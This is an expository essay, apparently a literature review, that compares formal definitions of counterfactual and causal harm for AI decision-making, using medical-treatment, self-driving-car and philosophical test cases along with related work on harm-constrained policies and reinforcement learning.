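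Theorem 4 has an exception if the default action is always available. An objective that rewards the agent only for taking the default action is factual, and it is never strictly harmful, because the default action does zero harm and no action can do less. The proof excludes this case by restricting the agent's options. The exception has little practical value, since an agent with that objective would never treat anybody. Any factual objective that leads the agent to treat patients in world A or world B still has the problem shown in the table.

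A larger qualification is that Theorem 2 assumes the harm-averse agent calculates harm from the correct causal model of whichever world it is in. Worlds A and B produce the same outcome data, so no agent that learned only from those data could tell them apart, whatever it was trying to maximize. The harm-averse agent does better only when it knows more about the mechanism than it could learn from those data.

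Theorem 4 also requires the objective to stay fixed. Richens and colleagues conclude that some shift would lead an AI health assistant to choose needlessly harmful treatments, even though its reward includes penalties from clinicians who compare its choices with standard treatment rules. That follows if the penalties stay the same. If the clinicians discovered the new mechanism and changed the penalties, they would supply the causal knowledge that the objective lacked.

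The theorem also does not establish how likely a damaging shift is, and it assumes both counterfactual harm and a default. If treatment 2 were the default, treatment 1 would be the strictly harmful choice in world A. Someone who rejects this way of measuring harm has no reason to accept that the agent went wrong. The theorem shows only that if the aim is to avoid counterfactual harm, no fixed score for actions and outcomes will achieve it in every environment.

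### What an agent believes about the harm it causes

An outside observer faces a similar problem when trying to tell whether an AI system expects its actions to cause harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI that acts on an internal causal model the observer can't see. They assume that the AI maximizes expected utility under this model, and that the model correctly predicts the outcomes of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the AI's decisions, their outcomes and the resulting utility, which is either 0 or 1 in the analysis of harm.

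They prove that these observations limit how much harm the AI can believe it causes but generally don't determine the amount. For example, if an AI gives patients treatment 2, its internal model could imply any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, the same range that the trial results allow. The range narrows when outcomes are more extreme. If every treated patient survived, the AI would have to believe that the treatment harmed nobody.

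An observer can learn even less about an AI's fairness from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues ask how much the AI expects a person's utility would change if that person had belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. The observations are always compatible with a change of zero, so an observer can never conclude that the AI means to be unfair. The observer also can't conclude that the AI is close to fair.

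Behavioural tests of this kind therefore can't determine whether an agent knowingly accepts harm. An auditor would need some access to the agent's causal model. Bellot and colleagues present their results as a reason to design and infer such models.

### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues tested harm aversion on choosing a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a dose-response model from a published meta-analysis of randomized trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The outcome was the improvement in a patient's symptoms on the standard Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which they used directly as the patient's utility. The default was a dose of zero.

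In the model, the improvement *y* at a dose of *a* milligrams a day is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where *f* is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces and ε is noise. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are themselves random, with means of 0.937 and −1.156. The average improvement rises with the dose, levels off and then declines. Because the coefficients vary, the spread of responses grows with the dose, and so does the chance that the drug leaves a patient worse off than no drug would have.

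The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without harm aversion and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Richens and colleagues consider such a large λ appropriate because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. Near the optimum, lowering the dose slightly loses little benefit and avoids much of the harm. They report that one lower dose halves the expected harm with 0.2% less effect, and that another cuts it by 90% with 2% less effect. With the published parameters, the second dose works out at about 16.4 mg, which is below the λ = 100 dose.

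The 90% reduction is small in absolute terms. The same parameters imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Benefit already outweighs harm by around 2,000 to one, which explains why even λ = 100 moves the dose by only 2 mg. So the study shows that harm aversion can sacrifice little benefit, but in a case where there was very little harm to avoid.

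Two assumptions also limit what the calculation shows about patients. The utility includes only the symptom score, so side effects don't count as harm unless they affect that score. The second assumption, which no trial can check, is that a patient's noise term ε would have been the same at every dose, so ε cancels out of the comparison with no treatment.

### Capping harm when a system restricts people's choices

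Later researchers have often set a limit on harm instead of weighing it against benefit. In an early example, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied systems that help people classify images. The system shows a person a short list of possible labels, called a prediction set, and the person has to choose from it. This can raise average accuracy, but the list can also leave out the right label. They define harm as a case where someone who would have labelled an image correctly alone gets it wrong with the system.

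Richens and colleagues would start from the answer a person gave with the system and ask what that person would have answered alone, whereas Straitouri and colleagues start from the answer given alone and ask what it would have been with the system. The average harm is the same either way, but the second approach lets them estimate it before deploying the system. They assume that shortening a list of labels never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, as long as the right label stays on it. Harm then occurs exactly when the person was right alone and the list leaves out the right label. Nobody can verify this assumption. A weaker version, about success rates, is testable but yields only bounds on harm, which they found were often far apart.

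Tests of the method used 32,431 labels that 145 people had given to noisy images without help, and 194,407 labels from 2,751 people who had used such a system. The method generally kept average harm below the chosen cap. But every system that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a cap of 1%.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply a cap to the decision whether to treat someone at all. They consider a treatment that helps 60% of a group and makes the other 40% worse off by the same amount. A rule that maximizes the average outcome would treat the whole group. For each person, their method statistically tests the hypothesis that the treatment would make that person worse off, and recommends treatment only when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

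Past data don't directly show whom a treatment harmed, so Jin and Egami use observable stand-ins. With data from a randomized experiment, they can guarantee that the probability of treating someone the treatment would harm stays below the cap, without assuming a particular model of outcomes. The guarantee covers outcomes with two values, such as recovery or no recovery. They applied the method to an AI intervention designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and report that it tightly controlled the harm rate.

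The cap limits the share of people harmed among everyone the system considers, including people it doesn't treat. With a cap of 5%, a system that treated only one person in ten could harm half of those it treated and still comply.

### Which groups to treat first

In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) start from a policy already in use and look for the change that most improves the average outcome while keeping expected harm under a limit. For expected harm, they use the highest value compatible with the trial data. They show that, under certain conditions, they can find the best change by ranking groups of patients by a priority score, which is the group's average gain divided by its worst-case harm. The highest-ranked groups are moved straight to whichever treatment is best for them, until the harm limit is reached.

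In one numerical example, a new treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 percentage points against 40. But the new treatment could leave up to 15% of the first group worse off, compared with at most 5% of the second, where it fails for only 5% of patients. Dividing each group's gain by the largest share that could be harmed gives scores of 0.50/0.15 = 3.3 and 0.40/0.05 = 8, so the second group gets the new treatment first.

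A harm-averse agent that took the current treatment as its default and used the same worst-case harm would change a group's treatment exactly when this score exceeded λ. Limiting total harm therefore amounts to choosing λ indirectly. Scauda and colleagues also reanalysed I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that compares several treatments, and found that accounting for harm could change which combinations of treatment and patient group deserve lower priority in further trials.

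### Harm penalties in reinforcement learning

The closest recent relative of harm-penalized utility comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy for a series of decisions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each decision the score

outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the probability, given the patient's current state, that the chosen action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have. The main version of the method penalizes this probability and ignores the size of the harm, so a trivial loss counts as much as a severe one. Another version accounts for the size of the loss.

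Their method first estimates the harm rate for every decision in a set of past records and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted records. Estimating the harm rate requires assuming how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. The data can't determine this correlation, so they recommend trying several values. They also show that a penalty and a suitably chosen cap on the harm rate lead to the same policy.

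The test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly records over five years and four possible drug combinations. The harm-averse policies cover nine settings, which combine three values of β with three assumed correlations.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned with a harm penalty | 4.90 to 5.70 | 6.5% to 13.0% |
| Treatment as recorded | 3.35 | 38.3% |
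| Random treatment | 3.36 | 33.9% |

The penalty cut the harm rate by between a half and three quarters, but it also reduced the outcome by 6% to 19%. That is a much larger loss than in the aripiprazole study, though the comparison is loose because the two studies measure harm differently. Even the policy without a penalty did less harm and achieved a better outcome than the recorded treatment.

These harm rates are estimates from the same kind of model used to train the agent, and they can't be checked because the records contain no counterfactual outcomes. In addition, the rate for the policy without a penalty is 26.8% under all three assumed correlations, even though the formula for harm depends on the correlation. The results are therefore weak evidence that the method is robust to the assumed correlation. Li and colleagues could measure harm more reliably in their simulations, where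 they knew each patient's outcome under both actions. In those simulations, the harm-averse policy did the least harm of the four policies and had the second-best outcomes.

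## Harm as actually causing an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. Their definition determines only whether an act caused harm in a single context, and they added a separate measure of how much harm it caused. Because the definition depends heavily on what "caused" means, they start from Halpern's definition of causation.

### Holding facts at their actual values

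Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's rock would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Her throw is therefore not a but-for cause, although she plainly broke the bottle.

We would explain why Suzy, and not Billy, shattered the bottle by pointing out that Billy's rock never hit it. Halpern turns this explanation into a test by supposing that Suzy didn't throw and Billy's rock still didn't hit, then checking whether the bottle would shatter. It wouldn't, so her throw was a cause.

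Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern wrote with Judea Pearl, also let a modeller change other facts, for example by supposing that Billy never threw. Those versions needed an extra condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause too, and critics kept finding counterexamples. The modified definition lets a modeller hold other variables only at their actual values, so it doesn't need the extra condition.

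Beckers and colleagues use a contrastive form of it, which names an alternative to the act and an alternative to the outcome. Let X be the act, with actual value x and alternative value x′, and let O be the outcome. In model M and context c, the fact that X took the value x and not x′ actually caused O to be o and not o′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** The act and the outcome both occurred: (M, c) ⊨ X = x and O = o.
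- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, such that changing the act while holding W at w changes the outcome: (M, c) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] O = o′, where o′ differs from o.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means "it is true in this model and context that", and the square brackets contain interventions. Holding W at w is an intervention that sets each variable in W to its actual value. If W is empty, the condition is the but-for test, so an act that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause.

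AC3 matters when X combines several events. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. When X is a single variable, as in all the cases below, AC3 holds automatically.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that this is the right definition of causation, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### The heart attack and the cannonball

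Batman's heart attack, which kills him a moment before a cannonball would have, has the same structure as Suzy's throw. Beckers and colleagues use five variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether Batman has a heart attack (H), whether the cannonball hits his body (C), whether he dies of the heart attack (S), whether the cannonball kills him (K) and whether he dies (D). There are three equations:

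- S = H, so a heart attack kills him;
- K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0, so the cannonball kills him only if it hits him while he is still alive;
- D = 1 if S or K is 1.

In the actual context H and C are both 1.

| | Heart attack (H) | Dies of heart attack (S) | Cannonball kills him (K) | Batman dies (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No heart attack | no | no | yes | yes |
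| No heart attack, K held at its actual value | no | no | no | no |

The second row shows why the heart attack isn't a but-for cause. In the third row, W contains only K. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, so AC2 lets us hold K at 0, and he then survives if he has no heart attack. The heart attack, rather than its absence, is therefore an actual cause of his death.

Under the same test, the cannonball does not count as a cause of Batman's death. If it had missed, he would still have died of the heart attack, no matter which facts are held fixed.

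These verdicts depend on the variables S and K. In a cruder model with only H, C and D, where Batman dies if he has a heart attack or a cannonball hits him, the heart attack alone isn't an actual cause of death, because the cannonball still kills him when C is held at its actual value. The modeller has to include the fact that the cannonball arrived too late, but AC1 to AC3 don't require the model to include it.

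Preemption of this kind also arises in more practical settings. When treatment 2 kills a patient who would have died of the disease anyway, the treatment is an actual cause of the death if the model records whether the treatment or the disease killed the patient. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that causes the deaths of refugees by bombing their camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

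### Three conditions for harm

To define harm, Beckers and colleagues add a utility U(o) for each outcome and a default utility d. An act X = x that leads to outcome o harms a person if the model contains an alternative act x′ and an outcome o′ that meet two conditions:

- **H1.** The person ends up below the default: U(o) < d.
- **H2.** X = x rather than x′ caused O = o rather than o′, and o′ would have been better: U(o) < U(o′).

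The act *strictly* harms the person if the same alternative also meets a third condition:

- **H3.** The alternative would not have left the person worse off: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have brought with nothing held fixed.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ. For Batman, "no heart attack" leads to survival if we hold K fixed (o′) and to death by cannonball if we don't (o″). Suppose being alive has utility 1, being dead has utility 0, and the default utility is 1. H1 holds because 0 < 1, and H2 holds because the heart attack caused death rather than survival. H3 holds because death by cannonball also has utility 0. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him.

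H2 formalizes a 2016 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Bontly. On his account, an event harms someone if the event, rather than some contrasting event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the state it causes. Beckers and colleagues add a default and a formal definition of "causes", which Bontly's account lacks.

Under H1, most failures to benefit someone don't count as harm. If Robin's default utility is the utility of having no golf clubs, Batman doesn't harm him by keeping a set rather than giving it to him. Whether Batman harms Robin therefore depends on what Robin's default should be, which the definition takes as given.

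Defining harm as causing an outcome below the default, without the comparison in H2, gives an odd result in an example from the philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg. Barney has a painful disease. Pill A alone cures it partly, pills A and B together cure it fully, and without pill A nothing helps. He takes only pill A because he wrongly thinks it works best alone. If his default utility is that of full health, taking pill A caused an outcome below the default, a partial cure, and so counts as harming him, even though he would have had no cure without it. H2 more sensibly implies that taking pill A did not harm him, since skipping it would not have led to a better outcome. Under H2, he was harmed by skipping pill B rather than taking it, because this caused a partial cure rather than a full one.

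Any alternative in the model can meet these conditions, whereas many philosophers compare an act only with what the person would most likely have done instead. In another of Carlson and colleagues' examples, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would have been under that likely alternative, which suggests that the Joker did not harm him. But the Joker could also have left Batman alone, and for Beckers and colleagues that possibility is enough for strict harm.

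This generality makes the definition computationally demanding. To apply it mechanically, an agent would have to search through every alternative act and every set of variables it might hold fixed. In a 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act caused harm is DP-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most useful models to be small, and note that the task is much easier when the but-for test is enough. Richens and colleagues are less hopeful, since even their simple model of drug doses has continuous doses and outcomes, which an agent cannot check one by one.

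### The car that steers into a fence

H3 makes a difference only when an act prevents something worse, as when the self-driving car injures Bob by steering into a safety fence. The manufacturer's standard gives the driver ten seconds to take over in an emergency, but this car will hit the stationary car ahead in eight. In such cases, the manufacturer therefore lets the system only do nothing or steer into the fence.

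In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024), Beckers and colleagues use the variables C (there is a stationary car ahead), F (the car steers into the fence), FH (it hits the fence), CH (it hits the stationary car) and O (Bob's outcome):

- F = C, so the car steers into the fence exactly when something blocks the road;
- FH = F;
- CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, so hitting the fence prevents the collision;
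- O = 1 if the car hits neither, 0.5 if it hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

Bob's utility equals O, and the default is 1, the utility of being uninjured.

| | Hits fence | Hits stationary car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Car does nothing | no | yes | 0 |
| Car does nothing, CH held at its actual value | no | no | 1 |
| Car alerts Bob, who steers clear | no | no | 1 |

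With the manufacturer's two options, the car's only alternative is to do nothing. H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default of 1. H2 holds because the car didn't in fact hit the stationary one, so we can hold CH at 0, and Bob is then uninjured if the car does nothing. H3 fails because, without holding CH fixed, doing nothing would have left Bob with a utility of 0, less than the 0.5 he got. The car therefore harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him.

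Carlson and colleagues say that a very similar case involves no harm. They say Bontly's account agrees, because the event didn't cause the injury in the contrastive sense. Beckers and colleagues disagree, and note that Carlson and colleagues never define causation, so nobody can check how they reached their verdict.

Bob's model has a third option, F = 2, in which the car alerts him and he escapes injury by swerving into the oncoming lane and back. All three conditions hold when the actual outcome is compared with that option, so the car strictly harmed him.

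The manufacturer and Bob can agree on the definition, the utilities and the default, and still disagree about whether "alert the driver" belongs in the model. Part of that disagreement is factual, since an engineer could test whether drivers can react to an alert and steer clear within eight seconds.

The rest concerns whether to count the software's options or the manufacturer's. If the software had only two options, the manufacturer's model describes the car's choice accurately. But the manufacturer decided which options to build in, and that decision also had alternatives. If Bob is right about his driving, leaving out the alert strictly harmed him, even though steering into the fence did not, given the software. If only the software's options counted, a company could avoid a finding of strict harm by building a machine with fewer options.

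Whether a rescuer causes harm can depend on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her from a fast river. If the model allows only this rescue or none, the rescue doesn't harm Betty, because she would otherwise have drowned. If the model also allows a rescue that leaves her arm intact, Veronica may have harmed her, depending on the default utility.

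The manufacturer can also argue that steering into the fence was justified. Whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. If the car had done nothing, Bob would have ended up with a utility of 0 instead of 0.5. In the manufacturer's model, then, both options harm Bob. A rule against ever causing harm would forbid both, so an agent also needs to know how much harm each option causes.

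The smaller theft and the mercy shot, which led Richens and colleagues to use two measures, fit the same pattern as the car. If Bob's default is to keep both dollars in one case and to survive in the other, Alice harms him in both cases, but not strictly. The definition can treat the cases differently only if they have different defaults. For example, the default for a man about to be tortured to death might be set no higher than a painless death.

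Beckers and colleagues think harm and strict harm rarely differ. The two differ only when there are at least three possible outcomes and an alternative that leads to a better result than the actual one if some fact is held fixed, but a worse one otherwise. Such cases may be rare in general, but a system that has to choose the lesser of two accidents would meet them regularly. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* nevertheless leaves out H3 for simplicity, so under its definition the car harmed Bob.

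### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues accept that an act must actually cause a bad outcome to be harmful, but they deny that this is enough. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer has a responsibility to help if he can. Of two enemy sharpshooters watching, sharpshooter 1 will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and sharpshooter 2 will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays ashore, and sharpshooter 2 kills the soldier.

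Let R stand for the rescue attempt, S₁ and S₂ for the shots, and D for the soldier's death. The equations are:

- S₁ = R;
- S₂ = 1 − R;
- D = 0 if R = 1 and neither sharpshooter fires, and otherwise D = 1.

The soldier dies whatever the officer does, so the officer's staying ashore isn't a but-for cause of the death. Whether it is an actual cause depends on what happens to the soldier if we hold some of the sharpshooters' behaviour fixed and suppose that the officer had tried to save him.

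| Held at its actual value | Sharpshooter 1 | Sharpshooter 2 | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fires | doesn't fire | dies |
| Sharpshooter 2 fired | fires | fires | dies |
| Both sharpshooters' behaviour | doesn't fire | fires | dies |
| Sharpshooter 1 didn't fire | doesn't fire | doesn't fire | lives |

AC2 requires only one combination that changes the outcome, and the last row is one. The officer's attempt stops sharpshooter 2 from firing, while sharpshooter 1 holds fire as he actually did. Staying ashore is therefore an actual cause of the death. The default must be higher than the utility of death, because otherwise shooting the soldier wouldn't count as harm. H1 and H2 then hold, so the officer harmed the soldier.

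Richens and colleagues think this verdict is wrong, and most readers will probably agree. Their own definition gives zero for both total and direct harm, which correspond to the first and third rows. They could also get a positive figure by excluding only the path through sharpshooter 1, but they see no reason to do so. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, in effect, there is harm if at least one choice of paths to exclude gives a positive figure.

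The published model is flawed because its equations imply that an unrescued soldier dies whether or not anyone shoots him, so sharpshooter 2's shot isn't an actual cause of his death either. The heart attack case suggests a fix, which is to add separate variables for being shot and drowning, and let the soldier drown only if nobody rescues him and nobody shoots him first. The shot is then a cause if we hold fixed that he didn't drown. The officer's decision is still a cause for the same reason as before, so the counterexample still holds.

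H3 doesn't rule this case out. If the officer had tried, sharpshooter 1 would have killed the soldier, whose utility would still have been 0. H3 requires only that the actual utility be no higher than the alternative's, so it holds, and the officer strictly harmed the soldier.

Richens and colleagues overlook this role of ties. They write that H3 implies H2 and doesn't involve holding anything fixed, which would make strict harm almost the same as their own counterfactual harm. That would be true if H3 required the alternative to be better, but H3 also allows ties, so strict harm can still depend on what the modeller holds fixed.

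Beckers and colleagues can't simply rule out ties, as a comparison of the cases shows.

| Case | Actual utility | Alternative, nothing held fixed | Alternative, best choice of facts held fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman's heart attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | strict harm |
| Officer stays ashore | 0 | 0 | 1 | strict harm |
| Car hits fence, two options | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | harm only |
| Car hits fence, alert possible | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | strict harm |

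The heart attack and the officer's decision have identical utilities, so no condition based only on those utilities can separate the two cases. If H3 required the alternative to be better, the officer would no longer strictly harm the soldier, but the heart attack would no longer strictly harm Batman either.

Beckers and colleagues accept that there is strict harm in another tie. A mother must choose which of her two children will live, and either choice would be equally bad for her. If we hold fixed that the child she chose survives, and suppose that she had chosen the other, both children live, so her choice strictly harms her. Many people would say instead that whoever forced her to choose harmed her. The calculation also fits poorly with a restriction elsewhere in their paper, which allows interventions only on complete outcomes, not on their separate parts.

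### Answers to the counterexample

The 2024 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* responds with a simpler case. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier obeys orders, but the other is an enemy spy who does the opposite. If the officer gives the order, the loyal soldier shoots; if he doesn't, the spy does. The victim dies either way, and the officer's choice only determines who shoots.

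The Halpern-Pearl definition makes the officer a cause of the death in both cases. That sounds right if he ordered the shooting but much less plausible if he didn't. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite the drowning soldier as a more complicated variant. They suggest one could appeal to the moral difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one, but set the issue aside because it concerns causation in general.

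"A Causal Analysis of Harm" is right about where the problem comes from, but that doesn't protect its definition of harm. The paper argues that a good treatment of preemption carries over directly from causation to harm. Mistakes about switches carry over in the same way, so an agent in the officer's position would count as harming the victim whatever it did.

The problem is also hard to fix without changing the verdict on the heart attack. Once we take the cannonball as given, the equations for the two cases are almost the same. Batman dies one way if he has a heart attack and another way if he doesn't. The only difference is that the cannonball's effect depends on whether his heart has already stopped, whereas the spy and the loyal soldier both respond directly to the officer.

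Researchers on causation have tried to separate such cases by adding information about what is normal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causality must involve more than the structural equations, and combined an earlier version of the definition with a theory of defaults. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) developed this into an account in which causation comes in degrees and depends partly on what is typical or expected.

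This could help with the spy. Officers don't normally order people shot without good reason, so refraining could count as a weaker cause than giving the order. It helps less with the drowning soldier, because his officer has a responsibility to help. A rescue attempt would be expected, which makes staying ashore look more like a cause. The verdict on the heart attack relies on supposing that a cannonball hits a living man without killing him. That is as abnormal as sharpshooter 1 holding fire during a rescue, so anyone who accepts the verdict can't reject the sharpshooter supposition just because it is abnormal.

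Another option would be to replace AC1 to AC3 with a definition of actual causation that doesn't count switches as causes. The new definition would still have to count the heart attack as a cause. Beckers and colleagues note that most of their analysis also works with other definitions.

They also object that Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame. Forest fires harm people without being at fault, so saying that someone caused harm is not a moral judgment. They make this point about a case in which Batman doesn't give Robin his golf clubs, and a thief then robs Robin, who has no club to scare her off. The reply is somewhat convincing there, because Robin would have escaped the robbery if he had been given a club. But the officer's decision made no difference to whether the soldier survived, so the verdict on him looks wrong even to someone who isn't asking about blame.

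The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* compares the two groups' approaches in detail but doesn't discuss the soldier. Philosophers of harm don't appear to have discussed the case either. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends the view that an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off relative to a historical baseline. A different baseline wouldn't settle the officer's case, because the dispute is over whether he caused the death.

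## How much harm: degrees, risk and many people

A yes-or-no definition of harm doesn't help the self-driving car choose, because steering into the fence and doing nothing both harm its driver. The choice depends on which option does more harm. Most real decisions also involve uncertainty and more than one person. *Quantifying Harm*, presented at a conference in 2023, extends Beckers and colleagues' definition to such cases. The full paper, first posted online in 2022, also contains a detailed analysis of the two treatments and proofs of how hard harm is to compute.

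### A number for each act

Suppose an act led to outcome *o*, and the default utility is *d*. Take any alternative act and any outcome o′ such that the original act, rather than the alternative, caused *o* rather than o′. The harm relative to that pair is

max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

The harm the act caused is the largest of these values over all such pairs, or zero if there are none. It is positive exactly when conditions H1 and H2 hold. The default caps the harm, so missing out on a windfall doesn't count as harm. The alternative's utility also caps it, so agents normally aren't responsible for shortfalls they couldn't have prevented.

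Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a tip. Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. A 20% tip is customary, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only $5 on her, and the restaurant takes tips only in cash. If she leaves $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm, even though the tip is far below 20%. If she had $30, a $1 tip would cause a harm of 0.19, and a tip of $20 or more would cause none. An agent that maximized the waiter's utility would leave all $30.

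(In one place Richens and colleagues misprint the formula, with the whole difference U(o′) − U(o) inside the minimum. By that version Alice would do 0.10 of harm by leaving $20 of her $30.)

The formula awkwardly rates the car's two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing, as equally harmful. Steering leaves Bob with a utility of 0.5. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary one, doing nothing would have left him with 1, so steering does 0.5 of harm. Doing nothing would leave him with 0 when steering would have given him 0.5, so it also does 0.5 of harm. If the fence injured Bob more seriously, leaving him with 0.3, steering would do 0.7 of harm and doing nothing only 0.3. An agent that minimized harm as the formula measures it would then drive into the stationary car, even though that is the worse accident.

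Condition H3 prevents this. In a footnote, Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version of the measure that sets the harm to zero whenever H3 fails. Under this version, steering does no harm, so the car steers. A system that must choose between two accidents therefore needs the strict version.

### The two treatments again

For the two treatments, let recovery be the default, with a utility of 1, and let death have a utility of 0. Each patient suffers a harm of either 1 or 0, so expected harm is the share of patients whom the doctor's choice harms. Beckers and colleagues get 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2. The remaining figures in the table follow from the same model of eight contexts.

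| | Compared with no treatment only | Compared with every option, but-for causes | Compared with every option, actual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The first column is the account of Richens and colleagues, and the last is that of Beckers and colleagues.

With treatment 1, 20% of patients die because they are resistant to it and not robust. Four fifths of these patients aren't allergic to treatment 2 and would have lived if they had received it, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

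Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic. Four fifths of them would have lived with treatment 1, which again gives 0.16. The other fifth, 4% of all patients, would have died whatever the doctor did. But treatment 2 is what killed them, and if we hold fixed that the disease didn't, they would have lived without the treatment. Treatment 2 is therefore an actual cause of their deaths too, and the total is 0.20.

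Without treatment, half of the patients die. Of these, 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% are both resistant to treatment 1 and allergic to treatment 2, so one treatment or the other would have saved the remaining 92%. The harm of not treating is 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46.

The middle column shows how much the comparison depends on the definition of causation. If only but-for causes count, the treatments tie, as they did when we compared survival rates. Both research groups conclude that treatment 1 does less harm, but because of different patients. For Richens and colleagues, the difference comes from the 10% who would have survived untreated and die of treatment 2, and for Beckers and colleagues, from the 4% who were going to die anyway.

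Even that difference depends on a detail of the model. Suppose one of those 4% receives treatment 1 and dies of the disease. We could hold fixed that no allergic reaction killed the patient, and ask what treatment 2 would have done. If the equations imply that treatment 2 cures the disease in allergic patients who survive the allergy, this patient would have lived. Treatment 1 would then be an actual cause of the death, and its harm would also be 0.20. The figure is 0.16 only if treatment 2 doesn't cure allergic patients even when it doesn't kill them. The description of the example doesn't specify which equations are correct, and no trial could determine this.

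### The best choice in hindsight

Richens and colleagues object that this method compares every act with the best possible one for that particular patient, as if the doctor could see the patient's context. They grant that the comparison might suit a doctor who could see it. But researchers usually measure a medicine's harms against a placebo or a control group. If treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, people normally call it less effective for them, and harmful only if those patients would have done better with no treatment. Richens and colleagues could make their own measure similar by taking the largest harm over all possible default actions, but they did not want to do this in any of their examples.

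Beckers and colleagues reply that comparing each action only with a default leaves too much out, and that choosing no treatment as the default leads to an inappropriate conclusion in this example. A doctor who treats no one does no harm on the account that uses this default, but does a harm of 0.46 on the other account, more than twice the harm of either treatment.

Comparing options two at a time can also lead in a circle. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three ways of managing tuberculosis where each switch from one to the next looks acceptable when judged by counterfactual harm, yet the last option is more harmful than the first. Giving every option a single number prevents such circles, and this can be done either by comparing all the options at once or by keeping one default throughout.

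The drawback is that an option's harm depends on which other options are on the list. If the manufacturer withdrew treatment 2, the harm of treatment 1 would fall from 0.16 to 0, although every patient who took treatment 1 would fare exactly as before. Likewise, adding a new drug would make the existing ones count as more harmful. That may be right for a doctor who has the new drug on hand, but it's less clear for one who has only read about it. The formula doesn't specify which alternatives were available, so the modeller has to decide.

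### Harm that may not happen

When the context is uncertain, the simplest approach is to average the harm over contexts. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor can either operate on a patient or prescribe medication, which keeps the patient stable (utility 0.5). Surgery cures the patient (utility 1) with probability 1 − *p* and kills them (utility 0) with probability *p*.

| | Expected harm, default 1 | Expected harm, default 0.5 |
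|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.5(1 − p) | 0 |
| Surgery | 0.5p | 0.5p |

(For a default of 1, the paper prints 0.5 and *p*, which overlooks the cap set by the alternative's utility. The ranking is the same.)

If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1 and surgery does less harm as long as *p* is below one half. A patient who has lived with the medication for years might have a default of 0.5, in which case medication does less harm. Beckers and colleagues count this in favour of their approach because it captures the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed.

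With a default of 0.5, though, the rule rejects surgery even if the chance of death is one in a billion, because it gives the cure no weight. An agent that maximized harm-penalized utility, with medication as its default action, could weigh the cure against the risk of death. At a 1% risk, it would operate unless its harm aversion λ exceeded 98.

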